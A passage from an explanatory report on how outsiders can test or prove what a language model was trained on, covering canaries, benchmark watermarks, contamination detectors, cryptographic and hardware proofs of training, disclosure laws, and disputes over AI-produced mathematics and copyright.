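The best-known canary, by contrast, is a single fixed string included in the files of the benchmark BIG-bench so that developers could filter them out of training data. The forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it. This shows that the string reached their training data, but other benchmarks and blog posts have copied it, so the models may not have seen any BIG-bench questions. A canary meant for proof should be different for each text and of no interest to human readers, so that nobody has a reason to repeat it.

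### Marking a whole collection

A model can easily fail to memorize a string that appears on only one page, so Wei and colleagues put the same random string in many documents. They then compare the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on that string with its loss on other random strings. In their experiments with small models, marking more than about 200 documents brought little further benefit. Longer strings made the result clearer. A larger training set weakened the mark, but a larger model memorized it better.

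To see whether this would work on a large model, they tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They used hashes that programmers had posted on the question site StackExchange, since a hash looks like a random string. Hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data were reliably detectable. One long hash stood out very strongly after only 12 occurrences, but some hashes repeated many times in a single document were hard to detect.

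A developer can easily strip out random strings. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, but a program can convert those back. A mark in the choice of words is harder to remove, and benchmark authors can add one by having a language model reword their questions, favouring "green" words chosen using a secret key.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, marked three benchmarks this way and trained models with one billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, adding the benchmarks up to 16 times. They then gave each model the marked questions and counted how often the next word it predicted was green. The p-value is the chance of a count at least that high if the model had not learned from the marked text. After four additions, the results were:

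| Benchmark | Size in tokens | Gain in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (a sample) | 325,000 | 5.1 points | 0.000002 |
| ARC-Easy | 112,000 | 4.3 points | 0.001 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64,000 | 3.1 points | 0.06 |

The test missed a real gain of three points on the smallest benchmark because there were fewer words to count. It detected every gain of nine points or more.

Sander and colleagues mistakenly call the p-value an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated. If 100 of 10,000 models have trained on a benchmark, a test that flags all of them at a threshold of 0.001 will also flag about ten of the other 9,900, so about 9% of the flagged models will not have trained on it. The key also needs a commitment made in advance, because someone who tries 1,000 keys afterwards can expect one to give a p-value of 0.001 or less by luck.

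Rastogi and colleagues mark each reworded version with a different key and use the unpublished versions for comparison. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions, it was probably trained on them. Although each question appeared only once in training, this test gave p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007 on the four benchmarks. The standard membership tests had done no better than guessing on them. The new test does better because it combines many weak signals across a whole dataset.

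All the versions being compared must come from the same process. Some earlier tests compared a human-written question with a machine's rewording, but models tend to favour machine-written text whether or not they were trained on it. A simple word-based classifier could tell human-written from machine-written text on four of five datasets, much as blind tests could recognise the period a text came from.

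### The published order

Authors who can't alter their questions can use the order in which they publish them to test whether a model was trained on the file. Even ten questions have 3,628,800 possible orders, and if the published one was chosen at random, a model that never saw the file should not systematically give it a higher probability than the others. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability of the questions in the published order with the average over shuffled orders. It splits the dataset into about 50 blocks, does this within each, and combines the results.

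Researchers tested a detection method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens with ten test sets mixed in, most of about 1,000 questions. The method gave p-values near zero for every set that appeared at least ten times, and it sometimes detected sets that appeared only twice. It found little sign of test-set contamination in four widely used public models.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied this test to several open models with seven billion parameters and flagged all but one, at a threshold of 0.001. That result is convincing only if the datasets were originally in random order. If authors sort questions by topic or put near-duplicates together, a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. Shuffling the questions with a public random value before release would remove this doubt.

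The test also works only if the model was trained on many questions together. If the training software separated them, the model could have learned every answer without learning the order.

### CoDeC and BenchChecker

Most existing benchmarks have no planted randomness, so newer detectors look for other signs. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoDeC, which measures the probability a model assigns to a text by itself, then measures it again with another text from the same dataset placed in front. The added text usually raises the probability if the dataset is unfamiliar to the model, but if the dataset is familiar, it adds little and can disrupt what the model has memorised. The score is the share of texts that became less probable.

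CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9% across 13 models, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. But the unseen datasets dated from after each model's cutoff, so the two groups differed in period and often in subject too. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers trained four models further on chosen datasets, and the scores for those datasets rose above 90%.

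Even so, CoDeC can't distinguish a dataset from closely related data. After training on part of the benchmark MMLU, a model also scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data. Some unseen datasets score as high as 60%, so they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

CoDeC needs the probability of each token, which many companies don't reveal. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for bug-fixing benchmarks that needs only the model's written answers. The first stage tests whether the model has learned the software project's code, by giving it the start of a sequence that recurs there and checking whether it produces the rare word that follows. If a model that hadn't learned the code would succeed 10% of the time, it would get at least seven successes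 in 20 tries by luck only about once in 420 cases. The second stage, which doesn't use the model, checks whether the project's code already contained the fix at the model's cutoff.

On three open models with known training data, BenchChecker had an AUC of around 0.9, while four methods based on token probabilities were close to 0.5. Wu and colleagues then applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs. The first stage classified every closed model as having seen every project, so the verdict on each bug depended only on the project's history and the model's training cutoff. When a company had not published a cutoff, the researchers assumed it was three months before the model's release.

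Removing the flagged bugs lowered the scores of the top ten entries by 5% to 12% in relative terms. One system using Claude Sonnet 4 went from solving 384 of 500 bugs (77%) to 122 of the remaining 174 (70%). Wu and colleagues attribute such drops to models having memorised the fixes. But most of the benchmark's fixes predate 2023, so for many of the remaining bugs, the projects later removed or rewrote the fix, and those bugs may be harder. On bugs that take a person one to four hours, the same system went from 14 of 42 (33%) to 6 of 25 (24%). Solving two or three more of those 25 would have closed the gap.

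### Copies, rewording and negative results

Copying and rewording affect these tests in different ways:

| Test | If the text has copies or close relatives | If someone rewords the text before training |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | May flag a text the model never saw | Usually misses it |
| Random canary | Detects any copy that includes the string | Misses it if the string is gone |
| Watermarked benchmark | Detects copies of the marked version | Gets weaker as the marked words disappear |
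| Published order | Detects copies in the same order | May still work if the order survives |
| CoDeC | May flag the dataset because of related ones | Often still detects it |
| BenchChecker | May flag a new project that reuses old code | Can't tell, as it checks the project's code and not the training data |

Reused code caused 90.3% of BenchChecker's false alarms about projects. Those projects were newer than the training data but contained code that the models had learned elsewhere.

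Synthetic rewriting is the most serious problem for planted marks, because developers now have models rewrite web text in bulk before training. This can remove a canary, a watermark and the original order while keeping every answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studies these reworded duplicates and tests whether training on some of them also raises scores on other questions from the same benchmark. CoDeC may detect this kind of familiarity but can't trace it to a particular text.

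A negative result is weak evidence that a model was not trained on the text. The model may have learned the answer from a reworded copy, or training on the text once may have left too faint a trace to detect. A developer could also remove the canary and keep the question, or train only on the answers, which Sander and colleagues say would evade their test.

The forum post is a particularly hard case because it is short, may have appeared only once, and has no canary. Suppose the critic thinks there is a 50% chance that the model was trained on it. The critic uses a test that flags 2.5% of the texts a model was trained on and 1% of those it wasn't, the best result with a model on the one-month comparison. If the test doesn't flag the post, the chance falls only to 49.6%. If it does, the chance rises to 71%, provided those error rates apply to this post, which nobody can check.

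## Can a developer prove what was in its training data?

The developer in the dispute can search its own training data for the forum post instead of guessing from the model's outputs. But if it finds nothing, the critic has only the developer's word for that. To prove it, the developer must show that the post was missing from a fixed collection of text, called a corpus, and that it trained the model on that corpus and nothing else.

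### Committing to a corpus

The developer can commit to a fixed corpus by hashing every document, combining the hashes in a Merkle tree and anchoring the top hash before training starts. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes such a tree for a training set.

Suppose the developer anchored the top hash on 31 January 2026. Every document under that hash existed by then, whatever date it bears, so the group's March page can't be one of them. A single anchor sets a latest possible date for billions of documents, most of which have no reliable date of their own.

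But an anchored hash doesn't show what the developer did with the corpus. The developer could anchor two corpora, one with the forum post and one without, train on the first and later reveal the second. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that link the finished model's hash to the hashes of the datasets and the start and end times of training. Anyone relying on these statements would still have to trust the developer to make them truthfully.

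### Proving that a document is missing

An ordinary Merkle proof can show that a document is in the tree, but not that one is missing, because the missing document could be anywhere. Sorting the hashes before building the tree solves this. Suppose the forum post's hash begins with 7c41. The developer shows that position 4,118 in the tree has a hash beginning with 7b9f and position 4,119 has one beginning with 7e02. The post's hash would have to lie between these two, but their positions are adjacent, so the post is not in the tree. For a billion documents, the two proofs need 60 hashes, or 1,920 bytes.

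This works only if the whole tree is sorted. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could hide 7c41 at position 900,000 and still show the two neighbours. Publishing all the hashes would let anyone check the order, and a billion of them take up only 32 gigabytes. It would also let anyone with a copy of a book check whether the developer had used that exact file, which few companies would want.

*Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) sketches an alternative that uses a tree in which each document's hash determines its position. The developer then proves that the position for hash 7c41 is empty, which shows that the document isn't in the tree. Someone checking the training can confirm that each document used was in its proper position without seeing the full list.

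Either proof covers only exact copies. If the post in the corpus ends with a space that the critic's copy lacks, the two have different hashes, and the developer can truthfully prove that the critic's version is absent. The developer may also have stored the whole forum thread as one document, in which case the post never had its own hash. For this reason, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set "an inherently fuzzy concept".

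Hashing smaller pieces helps a little. The developer could remove capitals and spaces and then hash every run of 50 words. A 200-word post has 151 such runs, so the tree would be far larger, but matching hashes would reveal a copy of the post inside a longer page. A paraphrase or a translation would still have different hashes.

### Tying the corpus to the model

The harder part is showing that the model came from this corpus alone. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives a simple example of how a developer could cheat, by training on a private dataset first and then on the declared one. To prevent this, a complete scheme would need five steps:

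1. The developer anchors the corpus.
2. A public formula computes the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents from the corpus, so the developer can't start from a model it has already trained.
3. The developer records every training step in a chain of hashes.
4. An outsider checks some or all of the steps.
5. The developer anchors the hash of the final weights, and users confirm that the model they are using matches it.

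Without the fourth step, the record could be consistent but false. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which describes such a chain for small learning systems, points out that an intact chain shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards, not that the stated training produced it. Developers could have the steps checked by letting someone repeat them, by supplying a mathematical proof, or by training on hardware that signs a report of what it ran.

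### Repeating parts of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a protocol for proving that somebody had done the work of training a model. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and logs the data used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training and compares the results. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic mean the results never match perfectly, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

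Attackers can exploit that tolerance and their control over the data. In *“Adversarial Examples” for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the attacker alters training examples to produce a false log that passes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) also describes logs that pass despite containing at least one update that honest training could not have produced. According to *SciCheck* (2026), such forgeries can take less computation than real training. The paper still uses a version of the method for scientific work and commits the checkpoints in a Merkle tree.

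The original protocol aimed to stop people who wanted to claim a model without paying to train it. But a developer with something to hide in its data may be willing to spend more than the training cost. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, called proof of training data, which requires the verifier to catch any false dataset that a developer could feasibly construct.

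Their main defence is to compute the random seed for training from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is a short random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document changes the whole order, so the developer can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular point in training.

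Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to test whether a checkpoint really came from the stated documents. They measure how well a model has memorised a document d as

M(d) = average loss on texts held out of training − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. This value tends to jump just after the model trains on d and then slowly fades. If the developer invented a checkpoint or joined two training runs together, the jumps or the fading will be missing. Testing 1% of the documents this way costs about 1.3% as much as the training itself. The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and public checkpoints of models with up to one billion.

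However, the memorisation test can't detect documents that the developer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know to test for them. Repeating a stretch of training revealed additions, such as 5% more data from a different source. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, so it can't yet detect copyright violations. A single forum post would be even harder to detect. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the data, weights and code. The developer could limit leaks by sharing these only on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust.

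*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes running the checks during training instead. At every step, the software hashes the documents and a compressed summary of the weights. It then repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. The summaries link each step to the next, so the developer can't add training between two recorded steps without altering the summaries. This slowed training by at most 19% for a model with two billion parameters. The system almost always detected altered data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

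Contaminating a benchmark may take much less. If the software repeats each step with a probability of 1%, the chance that it catches at least one of k false steps is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If the software repeats 1% of the training steps, its chance of catching a developer is 99.3% for 500 false steps and 63% for 100, but only 4% for four. To have a 95% chance of catching a developer who used four false steps, it would have to repeat more than half of the training. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each would fill less than half of one step in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. In Sander and colleagues' experiments with small models, four copies of a benchmark raised scores by three to five points.

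The fast version of the system has another weakness. It runs on the developer's own computers, where a deliberately scrambled program signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or modify this program, which is a bold assumption when an AI company has full control of the machine. They also describe a slower version that replaces the scrambled program with cryptographic proof.

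### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The developer could prove that a training step used only documents from the anchored corpus and led from one set of weights to the next, while keeping the documents and weights secret. If the developer proved every step, it would have no unchecked steps in which to hide extra data.

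The obstacle is the time it takes to compute a proof. *zkDL* (2023) reported less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters, while Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per step for an image model of similar size. *VeriLoRA* (2025) handles the largest models so far, with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts VeriLoRA's proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 18,000 steps would take 52 days on one graphics chip. The proof would also not cover the data that produced the original weights.

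*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines proofs of this kind with commitments to the data, including its sources and licences. Xia and colleagues report that the method takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four large graphics chips.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme. The developer would publish hashes of the corpus, the starting weights and the model's design before training, then hashes of intermediate results at every step. An auditor would pick random steps and parts of the calculation, and the developer would have to prove only that those were computed correctly. An independent device would also record the traffic between the developer's computers, because the developer could otherwise publish hashes for a training run that never happened.

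They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures (which use only some of a model's weights for each token), and many current models rely on both.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that updates the weights, for a model with even a million parameters. They call this proof the riskiest part of their plan. Their claim seems to contradict the results for *zkDL* and *VeriLoRA*, probably because those systems prove a version of the calculation in simplified arithmetic, whereas the new design has to prove the exact arithmetic that the chips performed.

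The term "proof of training" can mislead. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use it for a proof that a committed model reaches a certain score on texts an auditor chooses afterwards. As they make clear, this does not show which documents the model learned from. The proof took 131 seconds for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model that they covered.

Such a proof could still help with the cutoff. Suppose the developer had finished training in February 2026 and anchored a commitment to the weights. After the group published its question in March, the developer could prove how much probability those weights gave to the correct answer. Outsiders can already check this on open models, and the proof would extend the check to closed ones. It would also rule out the group's page as the source, whatever was in the corpus. It wouldn't answer the critic, whose forum post dates from October.

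### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some chips can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed report that identifies the program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signature covers the software loaded at launch and can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.

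The report identifies the software but not the training data. The developer would therefore need a training program that hashes every document it reads, checks it against the anchored corpus and includes the hash of the final weights in its signed output. Outsiders would have to inspect this program once to confirm it had no other way to take in data.

Secure hardware is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% when running a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none with 70 billion. It says organisations can also train models on this hardware, but the figures are only for running them. Older graphics chips lack this security feature. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely within a secure processor is often impractical. Its method instead has the secure processor recheck random parts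 of what an ordinary graphics chip computes.

Everyone who relies on the report has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of several widely used processors. This is a serious problem because the developer under suspicion may own the building where the server stands. Newer designs described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also prove that the server is a specific registered machine in a secured data centre. That helps if an independent cloud company runs the data centre, but then the critic has to trust that company too.

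| Method | Cost | Largest model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated steps | 1 billion parameters | Miss small undeclared additions |
| Checks during training (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion | The signing program runs on the developer's computers |
| Zero-knowledge proof (*VeriLoRA*) | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion | Covers only the fine-tuning |
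| Zero-knowledge proof with random checks (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Estimated 2% to 10% | None yet | Nobody has built it |
| Secure hardware | Under 7%, measured for running models | 70 billion, for running models | The owner may be able to tamper with it |

### Later fine-tuning and synthetic data

Even a perfect proof of one training run doesn't cover later changes to the model. A developer could complete the proven run, fine-tune the model on the forum post for an hour and release the result. With an open model, anyone could detect this by comparing the hash of the released weights with the final hash in the proof. With a closed model, the developer would need secure hardware or a further proof to show that the answers come from the proven model.

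Reinforcement learning makes a complete record harder, because the model generates much of its own training text during training. Nobody can hash that text in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply here. The developer could commit to the practice problems beforehand and log the generated text as it appears, but a problem set may contain a benchmark question.

Synthetic data creates a different problem, because the declared corpus can be complete and still have misleading dates. Suppose a developer wants a model with a cutoff of December 2024. In January 2026, the developer uses a newer model to rewrite pages from 2019 and dates the results 2019. If the newer model adds a fact from 2025, that fact appears in a document dated 2019. All the methods above would correctly confirm that the developer trained on this document, but none would detect the wrong date.

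Anchoring a corpus on 31 January 2026 limits the problem, because its text cannot contain facts that became known only in February. To support an earlier cutoff, the developer would have to label each generated document with the hash of the model that wrote it, then prove what data that model was trained on. If that data also included synthetic text, the developer would need the same proof for the model that generated it. The developer cannot complete this chain of proofs if any of the models belongs to a company that doesn't publish one.

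### Publishing the corpus

The simplest way to let others check a corpus is to publish it. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for Olmo 3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, along with the code and intermediate checkpoints. The institute's OLMoTrace tool highlights passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and links to the documents that contain them.

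Searching trillions of tokens this quickly requires an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that begins there. A program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 43 steps for 6 trillion tokens. If the phrase is missing, the program finds the two neighbouring entries it would fall between, as in the sorted Merkle tree. But this index covers every phrase instead of whole documents, so it would find the October answer inside a long thread. Since the text is public, people can also search it for paraphrases with any other method.

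A published corpus could still omit something the developer used. Outsiders with the checkpoints and the order of the documents can check by repeating parts of the training, although they would be as likely as any other verifier to miss a few extra documents. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) found persistent gaps in how developers describe their training data, even when the data and code were available.

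### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they don't publish the data itself. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum the summary must include. According to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, developers must give the date they last acquired or collected data.

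The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But a legal note on Mondaq says the Commission will not audit the training data, though it can act on complaints and on warnings from its scientific panel. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

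California's AB 2013 requires somewhat more detail about dates. Developers must state the period in which they collected the data, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. They must also say when they first used the datasets and whether they used synthetic data (Goodwin, 2025). The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The AI company xAI is challenging the law and asked a federal appeals court on 18 November 2026 to block enforcement against the company. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

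Neither law would settle the dispute over the forum post, because the dates of collection don't show which documents the developer collected.

| Source of information | What it shows about dates |
|---|---|
| Anchored corpus | Every document in it existed by the time of the anchor |
| Signed statement about the training run | When training began and ended, according to the developer |
| Published corpus | The full text of each document, with any date or capture time stored with it |
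| EU summary | The latest date of collection |
| California disclosure | The period of collection and when the developer first used the datasets |

### Inspection by an auditor

A developer that won't publish its corpus can still let an auditor search it, voluntarily or under a court order. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* mentions a US district court ruling that allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data for unauthorised use of their content. An auditor can look for paraphrases, translations and worked examples, which a hash-based proof would miss. The auditor can also check when each document was captured, if the developer kept that information.

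In an ordinary inspection, the developer chooses which files to hand over and could have deleted the forum post the day before. An anchored hash from January would prevent this. The auditor would hash the files, confirm that they match the anchor and only then search for the October answer. Even if the auditor searched for every form of the answer they could think of and found none, the critic could still suspect that the developer had trained the model on something outside the corpus, and only a check of the training itself could address that.

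## How are disputes about what a model could have learned decided?

Few people who argue about what a model could have learned can check its training. Mathematicians, judges and patent examiners have had to settle similar disputes with literature searches, company records and dated documents instead.

A model could have learned an answer if the answer was publicly available before the training cutoff, because the developer could have collected it. The critic can prove this with one independent snapshot from October, without examining the model. That is enough to refute the research group's argument that its model could not have learned the answer. An accusation of copying also requires proof that the model did learn the answer, so the critic would need evidence about the model or its training data, such as a long exact reproduction or a matching document.

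### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that tracks the many problems posed by Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave one of them to ChatGPT, which pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11, Scientific American reports.

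Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom, whose site listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil's post later disappeared. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution.

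Old papers settled the dispute without anyone having to examine GPT-5. One solution was in a side remark in a 1961 paper, so the result wasn't new. The mistake was to treat one person's unsuccessful search as proof that no solution existed.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, but number 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). For number 728, a forum participant called KoishiChan searched for an earlier solution and found none. KoishiChan had often found such solutions before, so this failed search was stronger evidence than most that none existed. Even so, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can disprove the existence of an earlier solution.

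How much a failed search means depends on how good the searcher is. Suppose there was a 50% chance that an earlier solution existed, and that KoishiChan finds 80% of those that do. After the failed search, the chance is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

A searcher who finds only 20% would leave it at 44%.

Earlier solutions turn up often enough to justify the effort. *From Solvers to Research*, using a public list of AI work on these problems, counts 57 that AI solved largely alone and for which nobody had found comparable earlier work. For another 24, somebody found such work afterwards. About 30% of these apparently new solutions therefore had a precedent, and that share can only rise if earlier work is found for any of the 57. A separate study screened 700 problems listed as open and resolved 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature.

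### New results from old ideas

A result can be new even if its main ideas are not. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from its model Astra and wrote that no one had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Mathematicians soon found that two of the ten drew on earlier papers, as Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. A bound on how tightly balls can be packed in high dimensions relied on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. The key step of a result about infinite groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

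OpenAI then corrected its announcement. Howlett links to a Wayback Machine snapshot of the original, so readers can check what the company first wrote. The papers disproved the claim that there had been no progress for a decade, but they didn't contain the new theorems. Miller considers the missing credit to be plagiarism. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers behind the result about groups, called its proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

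These reactions are compatible because contamination comes in degrees. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use a distinction made by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one extreme, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it combines known techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. They point out that testing models under controlled conditions doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to judge how much of each solution was already known.

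Sometimes a model's output plainly matches earlier work. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a question in coding theory and received an elegant proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. An identical argument is much better evidence that a model learned from earlier work than a shared idea is, though a short proof may be the natural one that anybody would find.

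For the largest results, experts have begun to examine credit together with correctness. Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but the committee had to decide whether this one proved the announced theorem and whether OpenAI had credited its predecessors. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier work was not properly credited. Such a committee has no power to search training data or punish anyone, but its findings carry weight because other experts trust its members.

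### A dispute over unpublished drafts

Published papers can't settle a dispute over work that was never public. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach unlimited speed in finite time, which solved a Millennium Prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working privately on closely related questions for about a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

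The two sides gave these dates, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their key results | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | A computer check confirms their first AI-generated proof | Buckmaster |
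| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and starts its agents on several famous problems | OpenAI |
| 5 September | The agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |

Anchored drafts and prompts would have let outsiders check these dates, but the main disagreement, still unresolved, is about whether the pair's drafts helped OpenAI's model. OpenAI recognises that the pair were first to prove their result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

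Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. According to his account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI later said that nobody had accessed specific user data for the proof. It considered it unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

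So the model could perhaps have learned from the drafts even though they were never public. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while users of personal accounts have to opt out. Whether the model could have learned from the drafts therefore depends partly on which accounts the pair used and whether those accounts allowed training. A training cutoff would help little, since OpenAI kept training the model during the project and gave its agents a newer version partway through.

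It is unproven whether the model learned from the drafts. Buckmaster says he doesn't know, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), a commentary by an unnamed writer. OpenAI points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's and that even the two Euler results are different. These differences are good evidence against direct copying but weaker evidence against subtler help, such as the model having learned which approach looked promising.

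A search of the training data for the drafts could reveal direct use, but it would miss information that reached people rather than the model. OpenAI's researchers had learned from the rumour that somebody had apparently solved a famous problem, and they launched the project because of it. No court or committee has ruled on the dispute.

### Copyright and training data

Copyright lawsuits can force a company to disclose its files. To win, a copyright owner has to show that the developer copied the work. US courts may infer copying if the defendant had access to the work, and so could have copied it, and the two texts are too similar for coincidence. Text that a model reproduces can be evidence of that similarity.

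The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles when prompted with their beginnings. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. The number of attempts is relevant to how often ordinary users would see such passages, but hardly to whether the model had learned them, because tens of thousands of guesses would not produce several paragraphs word for word.

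A Munich court reasoned similarly in November 2025, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought over nine German songs. The judges found that the lyrics were too long and complex for OpenAI's models to have reproduced them by chance.

If a model reproduces a text that it could not look up during the test, it learned from some copy of that text. The reproduction doesn't show which copy, because a newspaper article may also be on dozens of other sites, and lyrics may be on hundreds. It also doesn't show that the developer used the newspaper's other articles.

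A model's failure to reproduce a text does not prove that the text was absent from its training data. When authors sued Meta, the company did not dispute that it had trained its Llama models on their books. Yet its expert, using prompts designed to extract memorised text, could not get the models to reproduce more than about 50 words of any book. Without Meta's records, that result might have suggested that the models had not been trained on the books.

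Inspecting the training data therefore gives stronger evidence, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. In the New York Times case, OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data. In November 2024, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased the search results stored on one machine. The company recovered much of the data, but not the file names and folder structure. The lawyers told the court that without these they could not determine where OpenAI had used the copied articles. They also said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

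Company records were decisive in a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was fair use, and so lawful without permission, but that this did not excuse building a library from pirated copies. The records showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million of them. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, roughly $3,000 each. Among other conditions, a book qualified only if its copyright was registered before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Owners had to prove these dates, but they did not have to test the model.

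### Patents and machine-written disclosures

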